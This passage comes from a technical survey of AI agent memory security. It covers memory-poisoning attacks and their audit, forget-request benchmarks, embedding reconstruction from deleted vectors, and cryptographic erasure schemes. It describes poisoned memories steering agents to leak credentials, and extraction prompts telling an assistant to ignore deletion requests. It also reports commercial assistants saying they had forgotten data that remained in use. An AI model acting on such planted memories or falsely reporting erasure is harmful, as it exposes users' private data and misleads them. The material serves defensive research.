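Recording every text in the context as a parent creates the opposite problem, because too many memories get labelled untrusted. In the experiment by Ameur and colleagues, the average derived memory traced back to 167.1 source turns under this rule. Suppose that 1% of turns contain outside text, spread evenly. The chance that a memory has no outside ancestor is then 0.99¹⁶⁷ ≈ 0.19, so about 81% of memories would be labelled untrusted. A gate that stopped the agent from acting on any of them would make it nearly useless, and users would probably switch the gate off.

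Ouyang and Hou measured this cost in 13 scripted actions whose context mixed trusted and untrusted text. A rule that distrusted the whole context blocked every attack but allowed none of the legitimate actions. Checking the origin of each value separately also kept out all 13 of the attacker's values, but allowed nine of the actions. Raising τ would also limit the spread, but it makes the label easier to lose over a long chain of summaries.

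### Measuring what a memory caused

Provenance shows which sources could have affected an action. To show that a memory did affect it, an auditor has to compare what the agent does with and without that memory. For a set of memories M that includes m,

influence of m = P(action | M) − P(action | M without m)

A model's behaviour varies from run to run, so the auditor estimates each probability by replaying the same situation many times. Suppose Alice's assistant sends the false code in 16 of 20 replays when it has all its memories, and in none of 20 when the fact from the stranger's email is removed. The influence of that fact is 0.8 − 0 = 0.8. If removing a note about Alice's preferred delivery time leaves the rate at 0.8, the note's influence is zero.

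*MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses a close variant, which measures how much a harm score drops when one memory is removed and the event is replayed. It combines this measure with a check for memories that contradict their neighbours, then deletes the memories ranked most suspicious. On a question-answering agent attacked with MINJA, this cut attack success from 70% to 0% with GPT-4o and from 70% to 10% with DeepSeek. Deleting the same number of memories at random left attack success at 70% or more with both models.

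Reading an agent's memories may not reveal which one is harmful. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline-booking agent that retrieves five memories. One has unusual wording and scores as highly relevant, but it is harmless. Another looks routine but contains the attacker's payment address. Only neutralising the routine-looking one prevents the agent from leaking the user's credentials.

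### Why two guilty memories can both look harmless

Removing one memory at a time fails when another memory does the same job. Suppose the false code is in both a fact and a profile entry:

| False memories in context | Chance of sending the false code |
|---|---|
| Fact and profile entry | 0.8 |
| Fact only | 0.8 |
| Profile entry only | 0.8 |
| Neither | 0 |

Removing either the fact or the profile entry alone changes nothing, because the other remains. Each memory therefore has an influence of zero, although together they account for the whole effect. A split attack produces the opposite pattern, so the interaction measure that Gao and colleagues use is positive for the attack's fragments and negative for interchangeable copies like these.

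Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) prove in *MeClear* that this blind spot exists whenever either of two memories is enough to cause the full harm. They address it with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among players. The auditor adds the memories one at a time in a random order, notes how much each one changes the result, and averages over many orders. The fact receives the full 0.8 in the half of the orders where it comes before the profile entry, and nothing in the other half. Both memories therefore have a Shapley value of 0.4.

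In 285 test cases with two redundant false memories, removing one memory at a time found 12.3% of the false memories, while MeClear found 83.2%. MeClear needs more computation, however. Five memories have 32 possible combinations and twenty have over a million, so MeClear samples 16 random orders instead of trying every combination. The result also applies only to the situation tested. *MemCredit* (2026) stresses that a memory's credit depends on the task, the agent and the other memories in the context.

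*Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (2026) proves that looking for patterns in ordinary logs can't replace replays when the search always returns the same number of memories. Suppose the outcome is a baseline plus a contribution from each of ten retrieved memories. Adding 0.1 to every contribution and subtracting 1 from the baseline fits the log exactly as well, so the log can't establish whether a given memory helped or did harm. *From Attack Success to Attack Severity* (2026) reaches a related result for attacks. If two possible causes would produce the same observations, an auditor can't tell which one was responsible by watching the agent.

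Replays need good records too. Gao and colleagues combine the log of what entered the store, the list of memories retrieved for each task and the results of removal tests. With all three, they can tell whether a filter blocked a false memory, the search failed to return it or the model did not use it. If nobody logged the retrieved memories, Tan and colleagues suggest running the search again, but it may return different ones if the store has changed since. The replay also has to restore the state of the agent's tools without repeating real payments or messages. If the provider has since replaced the model, the auditor can only measure what the new model would have done.

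## Do agents forget when users ask them to?

In the tests published so far, most agents don't forget when users ask them to. Suppose an audit finds a false door code in the memory of Alice's assistant, or Alice no longer wants the assistant to store the real one. She would naturally tell the assistant to forget the code, which researchers call a forget request. The assistant may well reply that it has forgotten the code, but that reply is poor evidence that the memory store has changed.

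### A test with and without the request

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, built BEMULA, a benchmark of 50 long conversations between invented users and an assistant. The conversations run to 746 sessions and 36,900 turns in total. In each one, the user asks the assistant to forget something at least once. There are 135 requests of six types:

| Type of request | Number | Example of what the user wants forgotten |
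|---|---|---|
| Single fact | 32 | A routine physical examination in December 2024 |
| Combination of facts | 23 | A plan to study critical care nursing and a favourite cycling trail |
| Whole category | 26 | All financial information |
| Inference | 13 | How long the user has lived at their address, which they never stated |
| Period of time | 20 | Everything from around June 2024 |
| Replacement | 21 | An old taste in restaurants, which a new one replaces |

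If a test only asks about the fact after the forget request and counts "I don't know" as a success, a system that never stored the fact would pass, and so would one that had wiped its whole memory. Xie and colleagues therefore run every conversation twice. In the control version, small talk replaces each forget request and the assistant's confirmation, and everything else stays the same.

For question i, let zᵢ be 1 if the system answers correctly after the version with the request, and let cᵢ be 1 if it also succeeds on the matching question after the control version. Then

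credit for question i = zᵢ · cᵢ

If Alice's assistant can state her door code after the control conversation but not after the one with the request to forget it, z and c are both 1 and the assistant has forgotten the code. If it can't state the code after either conversation, c is 0 and it gets no credit.

The system answers each question in a fresh session, so the answer has to come from its memory. The questions test five abilities:

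- Retention: stating the fact after the control version.
- Forgetting: reporting the fact as unavailable after the request.
- Preservation: still stating three facts that nobody asked it to forget.
- Relearning: picking up a new fact of the same kind afterwards.
- Resistance to extraction: keeping the fact hidden from someone who asks indirectly, adopts a role, orders the assistant to ignore earlier deletion requests, guesses the value and asks for a yes or no, or pieces it together from related facts.

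### Two passes out of 135

The researchers tested six memory systems and a "full context" set-up that gives the model the entire conversation instead of external memory, each on up to three language models. A request passes only if the system correctly answers all of the request's own questions and the conversation's three preservation questions. The memory system LangMem, running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, had the best result, passing two of the 135 requests (1.5%). Two other combinations passed one request each, and the remaining 16 passed none.

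This measure is very strict. A request involves about 15 questions on average, so a system that got each one right 90% of the time, independently, would pass only about a fifth of requests (0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.21). The control condition also makes the extraction questions harder to pass, because a system that refuses a role-play prompt in both versions gets no credit, even though it has leaked nothing. The 1.5% is therefore not the share of requests after which the information stayed hidden.

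The separate scores are more informative. Each cell below gives the percentage with GPT-5.6-Luna, then with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

| System | Retention | Forgetting | Preservation | Resistance to extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | 84.4 / 75.0 | 26.8 / 53.6 | 73.3 / 46.0 | 27.6 / 32.9 |
| Naive RAG | 75.9 / 72.8 | 14.7 / 12.5 | 67.3 / 64.7 | 12.9 / 11.8 |
| LangMem | 50.4 / 92.0 | 37.9 / 40.6 | 20.0 / 74.0 | 25.6 / 35.7 |
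| Mem0 | 89.7 / 87.9 | 8.5 / 17.0 | 80.0 / 86.7 | 4.7 / 12.6 |
| A-MEM | 80.4 / 73.2 | 33.0 / 29.5 | 59.3 / 54.0 | 24.7 / 21.2 |
| LightMem | 92.9 / 94.6 | 17.9 / 12.9 | 88.0 / 94.0 | 18.0 / 10.4 |
| SimpleMem | 93.3 / 90.6 | 16.1 / 17.9 | 82.7 / 84.7 | 18.7 / 20.0 |

On Qwen3-32B, a smaller model, no system's forgetting score exceeded 14.7%. Relearning was rarely the problem, with scores of 71% or more throughout.

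Some of the forgetting scores are still too high, because the forgetting question for a replacement request only checks whether the system knows the new value, and there is no control. Every system on the two stronger models scored at least 61.9% (13 of 21) on these questions. Mem0's 8.5% with GPT-5.6-Luna is 19 correct answers out of 224. At least 13 of those were probably replacements, which leaves at most six successes in about 200 attempts at real forgetting.

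A language model graded the answers and agreed with a human on 98 of 100 sampled items, so grading errors can't explain scores this low. All the conversations are synthetic and come from one generator, which weakens the evidence for small differences between systems more than it weakens the overall result.

### Why the requests failed

Several of the systems have no way to act on a forget request. Naive RAG, which stores every turn and searches them by embedding, has no way to delete them. It stores the request as another memory, so if Alice types "Please forget that my door code is 74200", the store then contains a second record with the code in it. SimpleMem compresses each stretch of conversation into notes once and never edits them. LightMem updates and merges its entries, but only offline, after the conversation.

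A stored request to forget a fact can even make that fact easier to find. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, Ohrimenko (2026) gave two small OpenAI models the whole conversation and told them to remove anything the user asked them to. The test used 40 facts about two invented authors. GPT-5-nano answered 89% of questions about those facts correctly before the forget requests and 95% afterwards. Ohrimenko attributes the increase to the requests repeating the facts closer to the questions.

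Mem0's memory writer can delete facts, but it rarely did, and the system's failed answers usually stated the value word for word. Xie and colleagues never call Mem0's delete function themselves, since they are testing whether the system acts on a request in ordinary language. A developer who connected forget requests to that function might get much better results.

A-MEM can't delete a note either, but it can overwrite an existing note when a related message arrives. That probably explains why it did better than most.

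LangMem was the only system that could remove notes during the conversation, using a feature that is off by default and that the researchers switched on. The feature removes only notes that LangMem's search has just returned, so it misses others. On GPT-5.6-Luna, LangMem's forgetting score fell from 66.7% in the shortest conversations to 21.9% in the longest. It also deleted too much, including a street address that no request mentioned. Its preservation score was 20%, partly because of this over-deletion and partly because it retained only half of the target facts in the control version, where nobody asked it to forget anything. A fact that is missing from the control version earns no preservation credit.

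A model with the full conversation in its context can't delete a fact, only decline to repeat it. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash declined too broadly. In 66 of its 81 preservation failures, it gave a blanket reply that it didn't have the information. This kind of forgetting is also easy to undo, because the fact is still in the context. GPT-5.6-Luna's resistance score was only 9.7% when the questioner told it to disregard earlier deletion requests.

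When users asked systems to replace a stored value, the systems usually gave the new value if asked directly, but none scored above 30.5% for keeping the old one hidden in response to extraction questions. If Alice gets a new door code, her assistant will probably send couriers the right code while still holding the old one. That is mostly harmless for a door code, but may be harmful for an old home address or a former name.

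Requests to forget a category or a time period were the hardest, since they require the system to find many separate entries. Only LangMem and the full-context set-up ever scored above 30% on them. Most requests to forget a single fact also failed.

### Demonstrations on ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini

BEMULA tests memory software that developers can install. In August 2026, Ohrimenko tried forget requests and manual deletion on three commercial assistants.

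A user shared a fact with ChatGPT and asked it to forget it, but the fact reappeared in the next exchange. Another user asked Microsoft 365 Copilot to remove sensitive information. The information disappeared from the list of saved memories, and Copilot replied that it would not retain it. Copilot then referred to the information again because the chat history still contained it.

In the Gemini case, the user deleted the messages by hand. The user had told Gemini that they lived in Paris, then asked about a nearby river, swimming and museums. They deleted the two exchanges that named Paris, but the remaining replies still mentioned the Seine and the Louvre. When the user asked for a job application paragraph that included a preferred city, Gemini wrote Paris. The conversation took place outside France, so Gemini had not used the user's location.

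Each demonstration is a single conversation, so we can't estimate a failure rate from them, but they show that the problem also occurs outside research software. Ohrimenko informed the companies, which acknowledged the reports. When a user deletes a message, her own system, DeLLM, also deletes replies that the model wrote with that message in its context, so it would have deleted the answer about the Seine.

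### What the vendors' terms cover

None of these results clearly breaks the companies' published terms, which promise less than a user might expect from the word "forget". Their help pages describe several separate controls, and each removes only part of the information:

| Action | What it removes | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: choose "Don't mention this again" | Nothing | The original chat, file or email |
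| ChatGPT: delete a saved memory | That entry | Mentions in past chats |
| ChatGPT: delete a chat | The chat | Separate saved memories and files |
| Copilot: delete a saved memory | That entry | Details inferred from chat history |
| Copilot: turn off personalisation from chat history | All inferred details, after 30 days | Saved memories |
| Gemini: delete one activity item | That item | Later replies that drew on it |

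OpenAI tells ChatGPT users who want to remove a remembered fact completely to delete both the saved memory and the chat where they first shared it. Users also have to remove the fact from the memory summary, other chats (including archived ones), Library files and connected apps, so they need to remember everywhere it appeared. Disconnecting an app stops future access but doesn't delete past conversations that used its content.

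Deletion also takes time. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a deleted chat disappears from the user's account immediately, and the company schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. OpenAI may keep a chat longer if it has legal or security obligations to do so, or if it has already separated the chat from the user's identity. It may also keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days, for safety and debugging.

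Microsoft describes two steps for fully deleting something from Copilot's memory. The user deletes the saved memory, then either turns off personalisation from chat history or contacts their IT administrator. Turning off personalisation deletes every inference from past chats, not just the unwanted one, and the inferences come back if the user turns it on again within 30 days. A user can be more selective by deleting every chat that mentions the fact, and the inferred details then disappear within seven days, according to Microsoft's page for administrators. Ohrimenko's Copilot user had only deleted the saved memory.

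According to the same page, an organisation's rule to delete Copilot chats after three months doesn't apply to the memories Copilot made from those chats, and changes to memory leave no entries in the audit log.

Google lets users delete individual items from their Gemini activity, and by default it deletes activity older than 18 months. Google aims to remove deleted items from view immediately and then starts removing them from storage. A public link to a shared chat remains after the user deletes the chat. In 2024, Google stated that it kept conversations seen by human reviewers for up to three years, separately from the user's account, even if the user deleted their activity.

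The terms are reasonably clear to anyone who reads them. But an assistant can tell a user that it has forgotten something when, under those terms, only one of several copies has been deleted.

### What stays on the disk

Even a complete deletion through the interface is often only a logical deletion, meaning that the program stops returning the record but copies may remain in storage.

Search indexes can keep embeddings after they are deleted. Many vector databases arrange embeddings in a hierarchical navigable small world (HNSW) graph, where each embedding links to some of its near neighbours. A search follows these links towards the query. Removing an embedding requires repairing the links around it, which is slow, so databases commonly mark it as deleted and leave it in the file.

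Ordinary databases can also retain deleted data. In SQLite, a database engine that keeps everything in one file, a standard delete command marks space as reusable without overwriting it, so the old bytes can survive until new data replaces them. History tables deliberately keep earlier versions of a record so that someone can undo a change. Some ChatGPT plans offer a version history for saved memories, and Graphiti keeps outdated facts with an end date.

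If Alice deletes her door code on Friday, Thursday night's backup still has it. OpenAI says its backups may keep deleted Library files for up to 30 more days. Restoring an old backup could also bring a deleted memory back into use unless the operator repeats the deletion.

### Reconstructing text from a deleted embedding

Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost Vectors*, tested what an attacker could learn from these leftovers. The attacker needs to be able to read the database's files, for example through a stolen backup, badly configured cloud storage or a job at the hosting company. Someone who can only chat with the agent could not do this.

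The researchers stored 5,000 Wikipedia extracts in ChromaDB, a popular vector database, and deleted 500 of them with the standard command. ChromaDB no longer returned those records, but its files took up as much space as before. When the researchers read the index file directly, they recovered all 500 deleted embeddings essentially unchanged.

The evidence for the other two databases is weaker than the paper suggests. The FAISS index it tested has no delete command, so an application has to hide unwanted records itself. The researchers couldn't extract embeddings from Weaviate's files and saw only that its disk use grew slightly after deletion, which is consistent with the deleted data persisting but doesn't prove it.

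To turn an embedding back into text, they used Vec2Text, an existing method that works by repeated guessing:

1. A model makes a first guess at the text.
2. The program computes the guess's embedding and compares it with the stolen one.
3. A corrector model, trained to relate differences between embeddings to changes in wording, rewrites the guess to bring the two closer.
4. The program repeats the comparison and the rewriting, keeping the most promising versions.

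One round of correction reached 98% of the final quality and took about 31 milliseconds per record. At that speed, a single graphics processor could work through a million deleted records in under nine hours.

How much it recovered depended heavily on the kind of text:

| Deleted text | Details recovered |
|---|---|
| 98 Wikipedia biographies of living people | 46.4% of places, 25.5% of people's names, 6.2% of organisations |
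| 1,000 invented clinical records | 73.4% of genders, 49.9% of surnames, 28.0% of diagnoses, no dates of birth or record numbers |
| 1,000 simulated patient histories | All ages and genders |
| 100 real intensive-care records | Almost nothing |

Two tests indicate that Vec2Text recovered the names from the embeddings rather than by chance. When the researchers gave it 200 random embeddings, 42% of the outputs contained a person's name, but none matched a patient's surname. They also picked 50 deleted Wikipedia records whose names and places appeared nowhere in the remaining data, and Vec2Text recovered at least one of those names or places from nine of the records.

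Whole sentences were recovered much less accurately. The Wikipedia extracts scored 0.207 on ROUGE-L, a measure from 0 to 1 based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. The paper compares this with 0.000 for encrypted embeddings, but embeddings buried in random noise still scored about 0.073, because fluent text shares some common words with almost anything. About a third of the 0.207 may therefore come from common words that are no use to an attacker.

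The real intensive-care records scored 0.005. Training the corrector on medical text and widening its search raised the score to 0.232 on held-back records, so a poor result today doesn't mean a stolen file will stay unreadable.

The attacker also seems to need a corrector that suits the embedding network. The paper claims otherwise because its reconstructions scored as close to the originals on three other networks. But that test only compares finished texts, and doesn't involve reconstructing anything from another network's embeddings. When the researchers did try embeddings from OpenAI, the score was 0.020.

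A deleted embedding could well reveal Alice's name and the fact that she has a door code. The code's digits are probably safer, since Vec2Text never recovered a date of birth or a medical record number. But a memory store usually keeps the text as well as the embedding, and if the text survives in a free page or a backup, the thief can read it.

Rebuilding the index without the deleted records removes their embeddings from the new file, but not from copies of the old one. Chakraborttii and colleagues instead propose cryptographic erasure, which makes data unreadable by destroying the key that decrypts it. Encrypting 500 deleted embeddings and discarding the key took 2.5 milliseconds, and Vec2Text then recovered nothing. Copies made before the encryption remain readable. The key must also be erased completely. If the operator kept it in SQLite, an ordinary delete command could leave it in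 a free page.

### Does a deleted record still affect searches?

Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues (2026) argue in *Ghost Echoes* that a deleted record continues to affect later search results because the links in the HNSW graph formed while it was there. An attacker could then detect the deletion through ordinary queries, without access to any files.

Researchers stored 500 invented personal records in ChromaDB and chose 18 to delete. They ran the experiment three times, for a total of 54 trials. In each trial, they ran a search that ranked the target record first, deleted the record and ran the search again. They averaged the embeddings of the top five results before and after the deletion, and measured the distance between the two averages. The median distance was 0.1522, compared with 0.0412 when they instead deleted a similar record from outside the top five. Deleting the target caused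 the larger shift in 53 of the 54 trials.

But the top five would change even if the deletion were perfect. The target x was one of the original five results, and another record r takes its place. If the other four stay the same, they cancel out, and

distance between the averages = |x − r| / 5

A distance of 0.1522 therefore means that x and r are about 0.76 apart, or have a cosine similarity of about 0.71. That similarity is normal for two records on related subjects.

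The right comparison is with an index that never contained the record. Mukkuzhi and colleagues define erasure this way but consider such an index unobservable, so they compare against deleting a similar record instead. Yet they also rebuilt the index from scratch without the target record, which is very close to the comparison they needed, and the result was again 0.1522. They conclude that rebuilding fails to remove the record's influence. A simpler explanation is that there was no influence to remove, and the experiment measured the record's absence.

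The smaller figure, 0.0412, is harder to explain, because deleting a record outside the top five shouldn't change those five. It could be a real side effect of deletion in this kind of index, but the paper treats it only as a baseline.

The proposed attack also has a practical weakness. The attacker has to run the search before the deletion to have something to compare, and the search then returns the record itself.

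The paper's check on ordinary deletion is more convincing. In 270 trials across five databases, a deleted record never reappeared among the top 40 results. Database delete commands therefore keep a record out of later searches if they target the right record, but most of the memory systems in BEMULA never issued such a command.

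## Can everything derived from a memory be found and erased?

An operator can find and erase everything derived from a memory, but only if the agent recorded what the memory writer was reading each time it wrote something. Even then, one forget request can remove far more than the user wanted to erase. Three methods from 2026, DeLLM, MemoRepair and LinEra, differ mainly in how they limit that loss and in what a thief could still read afterwards.

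*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when a deletion ignores derived memories. The researchers gave an agent an invented secret, let it build a summary that contained the secret, and then deleted the original message. A single question recovered the secret in 68% of cases in one set of 200 invented profiles and 64% in another. Agents that went through the same steps without receiving the secret never produced it. When the researchers also deleted every summary built from the original message and rebuilt the summaries from the remaining records, no secret came back. These summaries were stored records joined together, so the program could trace each line to its exact source. Tracing is much harder when a model paraphrases and combines the records.

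### The set to erase

Let Φ be the set of sources that a user wants the agent to forget. The set to erase is

E(Φ) = Φ ∪ {o : at least one ancestor of o is in Φ}

which means the sources themselves and all their descendants. Ameur and colleagues call this the lineage closure.

For Alice's door code, Φ contains only her Monday message, s. The set to erase is {s, f, r, w} plus the embedding of each, where f is the fact, r the daily summary and w the weekly profile entry. If the agent wrote a shopping list on Thursday without any of these records in its context, the list stays. The nightly backup holds another copy of each member of the set but adds no new members.

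Following the links also finds information that has been split across records. Saleh and colleagues stored a code as three labelled parts in separate records, along with the rule for joining them. No record contained the whole code, so a search for it would have found nothing, yet three models rebuilt it in 62–99% of cases. Erasing everything derived from the source reduced this to zero. When only one part was missing, no model could give the full code, but each of the other two parts still appeared in 66–100% of the answers. A test that checks only for the full code would miss this partial leak.

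### Which texts count as parents?

The set of memories to erase is only as accurate as the recorded links between each memory and its parents, the texts it came from. Ameur and colleagues compare two rules for recording these links. Under the sound rule, a new memory's parents are all the texts in the writer's context: the new messages, the recent conversation and any retrieved memories. Under the attributed rule, the parents are only the texts that the writer seems to have used. In their experiments, these were the three texts whose embeddings were closest to the new memory's.

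The sound rule guarantees that every memory outside the set to erase is independent of Alice's message. We can show this by going through the agent's records in the order it wrote them. A memory outside the set can't have a parent in the set, or it would be in the set too. The writer therefore saw only text that doesn't depend on Alice's message, so what it wrote can't depend on her message either.

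The attributed rule has no such guarantee. If the daily summary is mostly about a dinner and mentions the door code in half a sentence, its embedding will probably be closest to the messages about the dinner, and the rule will miss the link to the code. In the run with 35 planted secrets, this rule left behind memories that mentioned the topics of three of the secrets. But it erased only 56 records, while the sound rule erased 526.

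A better estimate of what the writer used would narrow this gap. *Sightline*, by Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), estimates it from the model's attention. The paper proves that a small change in one part of the prompt can affect the output only through later tokens' attention to that part. But a model gives every part at least a little attention, and a part that gets very little can still decide the answer. Sightline therefore sets its cut-off from labelled examples. In tests on prompts from open-source programs, it missed about 1% of the inputs that had influenced the output and dropped 44–66% of those that had not.

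Erasure may be inadequate even when only 1% of the links are missing, because one missing link hides everything beyond it. In a test of MemoRepair, removing 1% of the links at random left 17.7% of the affected records in use, and removing 5% left 61.8%. This is roughly what one would expect if finding each record required about 19 links to be present.

*Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) describes a safer way to drop parents. The method looks for a smaller set of texts that supports the model's answer about as well as the full context does, then runs the model again on that set alone. The new answer can't copy details from the discarded texts, which affect it only through the choice of which texts to keep.

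They designed this for trust labels, where the program has only a few combinations to try. If a user could ask the agent to forget any single message, each message would need its own label and the search would take much longer. For now, of these, only the sound rule can support a promise of erasure, and the practical problem is making it less destructive.

### DeLLM: give the model less to read

Ohrimenko's system, DeLLM, keeps the sound rule and restricts what the model reads. It stores every message in a database outside the model. For each new question, it retrieves at most five earlier messages, chosen by cosine similarity, and sends them to the model in a fresh session. It then records links from the question and the retrieved messages to the model's reply. When a user asks to delete a message, DeLLM follows the links forward and deletes every reply that depended on it.

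Most chatbots automatically put the latest exchange in the context, but DeLLM deliberately doesn't. If the context for each reply includes the previous one, every reply depends on all those before it, so deleting an early message means deleting the rest of the conversation. A running summary in the context has the same effect.

Ohrimenko tested deletion with 40 facts about invented authors and with 100 invented personas. The table shows how often the model correctly answered questions about the deleted facts and about facts the user wanted to keep. The column for a model without memory shows how many deleted facts it could guess.

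| Model and data | Deleted facts, before → after | Same facts, model without memory | Kept facts, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano, authors | 95% → 27.5% | 32.5% | 83.5% → 89.3% |
| GPT-5-nano, authors | 92.5% → 37.5% | 35% | 76.3% → 85.3% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, personas | 100% → 2.5% | 1% | 100% → 100% |
| GPT-5-nano, personas | 100% → 2.5% | 1.7% | 99.7% → 100% |

After deletion, the model scored about the same as one that had never received the facts. Ohrimenko puts the largest excess over that baseline at 1.5 points, but her results show 2.5 points for GPT-5-nano on the facts about authors, which is one answer out of 40.

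Reading only five messages had mixed effects on other questions. On long conversations between two people, DeLLM answered 79% and 69% correctly with the two models, compared with 84% and 76% when the same models had the whole conversation in context. On the author facts, where the full history was long and repetitive, DeLLM answered 89% and 84% correctly, compared with 68% and 82% with the full history.

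Ohrimenko also compared DeLLM with a system that deletes every message similar enough to the request. To forget as much as DeLLM did on 20 of the personas, that system had to delete so many messages that its accuracy on the facts it was supposed to keep fell from 100% to 25.8%.

DeLLM records no links between the user's own messages. If Alice writes "I live in Paris" and later "I usually run along the Seine", deleting the first message leaves the second, which still suggests where she lives. In the tests, deletion requests named the exact message to delete, which real users often won't do. And DeLLM may only mark messages as removed, so it offers no protection against someone who steals the database.

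### MemoRepair: withdraw, rebuild and republish

Deleting every descendant is wasteful when most of what they contain is still valid. Alice's weekly profile might hold twenty facts that have nothing to do with her door. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, describe a system that rebuilds such records after a deletion, a correction or a change to an outside tool that makes stored procedures obsolete. It works in four steps:

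1. It takes the source and all its descendants out of service, so that the agent can't use them during the repair.
2. It works out which descendants it could rebuild from the information that remains. It can recompute a cached result, have a model rewrite a summary or procedure, or retrain a small neural network that the agent uses as a learned skill.
3. It chooses which of these are worth rebuilding.
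4. It rebuilds them in order, tests each new version and returns it to service only if it passes and the rebuilt records it relies on have passed too.

The choice in step 3 is difficult because some repairs need others. Let wᵢ be the value of rebuilding record i, cᵢ its cost and xᵢ a variable that is 1 if the system rebuilds it and 0 if not. MemoRepair maximises

Σ (wᵢ − λcᵢ) xᵢ, with xᵢ ≤ xⱼ whenever i needs the rebuilt version of j

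where λ sets how much cost counts against value. Suppose Alice's profile entry has a net value of +5 but needs the daily summary, whose net value is −2 because it is expensive to rewrite and of little use by itself. A delivery routine is worth +1 but needs an old digest worth −3. The best choice is to rebuild the profile entry and the summary, for a net gain of 3, and leave the other two out of service.

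With four records, anyone can see this. With fifty there are over 10¹⁵ combinations, so MemoRepair turns the choice into a minimum-cut problem, which computers solve quickly and exactly. Imagine a network of pipes running from a start to an end:

- A pipe runs from the start to each record with a positive net value, with that value as its capacity (5 for the profile entry, 1 for the routine).
- A pipe runs from each record with a negative net value to the end, with the size of the loss as its capacity (2 for the summary, 3 for the digest).
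- A pipe of unlimited capacity runs from each record to any record it needs.

A minimum cut is the set of pipes with the smallest total capacity that, once blocked, stops all flow from start to end. Blocking a pipe at the start means giving up a record, and blocking one at the end means making a repair. For the profile entry, the cut blocks the end pipe (capacity 2) instead of the start pipe (capacity 5). For the routine, it blocks the start pipe (capacity 1) instead of the end pipe (capacity 3). The system rebuilds the records still connected to the start, which are the profile entry and the summary.

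Zhao and colleagues tested MemoRepair on two sets of agent tasks, ToolBench and MemoryArena. Six existing memory systems, including Mem0, Graphiti and A-MEM, left 70–94% of the affected records in use after their source changed. MemoRepair left none, which step 1 ensures as long as the links are complete. It restored 91–94% as many records as attempting every possible repair did, using 57–76% of the resources. A simpler method that picked repairs by their ratio of value to resources used restored fewer records and usually used more resources.

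Even so, most descendants of a deleted source were never restored. After deletions, MemoRepair restored 22.4% of the repairable records on ToolBench and 5.1% on MemoryArena, where most records couldn't be rebuilt without the deleted source. It did better after corrections (45.1% and 33.1%), because a correction supplies a replacement for the source. The benefit to the agent's work is uncertain, because the paper's "task" score is a formula that penalises missing and outdated records, not a count of completed tasks. On that score, MemoRepair beat plain removal by at most about 1.4 points.

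### Repair after poisoning

The same steps apply to a poisoned memory. The operator would treat a false door code as a source that needs correction, withdraw everything derived from it, and rebuild those records with the real code. Zhao and colleagues didn't test this on poisoned memories, but other experiments suggest that both provenance and rebuilding matter.

*memorywire* describes a test with 30 hostile entries of five kinds. Each cleanup procedure's score combines how many hostile entries it removes, how much useful memory it keeps and whether the false content comes back. Doing nothing and wiping the whole store both score zero. Deleting every entry from an untrusted source scored 0.64, the best of seven procedures. It eradicated every kind except false content mixed with genuine information. Content detectors from OWASP Agent Memory Guard, which look for commands and leaked secrets,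 scored 0.036.

The main difficulty is removing bad memories without losing good ones. *MemSecBench* (2026), another test of repair after successful attacks, found that in 30.2% of cases the agents removed the false content but also lost genuine memories.

Deletion can also leave the agent without the right answer. In one case from *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026), a false button label spread from an observation of a web page to a derived fact and then to a stored answer. Methods that only deleted the three false memories couldn't recover the correct label. The paper's own method looked up the page again, wrote three new memories from it and got the answer right.

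### LinEra: make every descendant unreadable

Neither DeLLM nor MemoRepair deals with deleted text that survives in database files and backups. Cryptographic erasure, an established method for disposing of storage media, addresses this text by destroying the encryption key instead of overwriting the data. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) defines the aim of sanitization as making access to the data infeasible for a given level of effort. NIST (2025), the US standards agency that published the guide, describes cryptographic erasure as common across all encrypted media.

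If each record in an agent's memory has its own encryption key, destroying the key to Alice's message leaves intact the key to a fact derived from it, such as "Alice's door code is 74200". LinEra, which Ameur and colleagues published in November 2026, solves this by making each memory's key depend on the keys of the memories it was derived from.

Every record has a random public tag t, and the system holds a secret state S. A function F turns S and a tag into a key. For a source s,

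kₛ = F(S, tₛ)

For a derived memory d with m parents,

k_d = HKDF(k₁ ‖ k₂ ‖ … ‖ kₘ ‖ F(S, t_d); I_d)

Here k₁ to kₘ are the parents' keys, ‖ means joining them end to end, and I_d is a public label containing the record's tag. HKDF is a standard one-way function that mixes its inputs into a new key. Nobody can compute that key without all the inputs.

The system can "puncture" F at one tag, after which F still works for every other tag. S starts as a single random number at the top of a tree. Hashing that number in two different ways gives its two children, hashing each of those gives two more, and so on for 32 levels. A tag's 32 bits give a path down the tree, left or right at each level, and the number at the bottom is the tag's key. To puncture F at a tag, the system discards the numbers along that tag's path and keeps only the 32 that branch off it. From those it can compute every other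 key in the tree, but not the one at the end of the path, because hashing can't be reversed.

When Alice asks the agent to forget her message, LinEra punctures the message's tag, after which nobody can compute the message's key. Computing the keys of the fact and the daily summary requires that key, and computing the profile entry's key requires the summary's key, so all four records become unreadable. This includes copies in old backups that the operator can't edit. But an old copy of S in a backup would undo the erasure, so the operator has to keep S out of the backups, for example in a hardware security module.

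A derived memory's key also contains its own term, F(S, t_d), so the operator can erase a false fact and the memories derived from it without affecting the message the fact came from.

LinEra still follows the links to clear keys from working memory and to rebuild the search index. It encrypts embeddings in groups, under a key that depends on every record in the group, so forgetting one record would make the other records' embeddings impossible to decrypt. LinEra therefore decrypts the group just before the puncture and re-encrypts the remaining embeddings afterwards. If it crashes in between, it can recompute them from the surviving text.

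### The proof and its assumptions

Ameur and colleagues imagine an attacker who collects every encrypted record the system ever stores, including deleted ones, and the whole lineage graph. After the forget request, the attacker also steals the current S. The proof that the forgotten records stay secret has three steps:

1. The stolen S contains only numbers that branch off the punctured path. The attacker would have to guess a hidden 256-bit number to recover the missing key.
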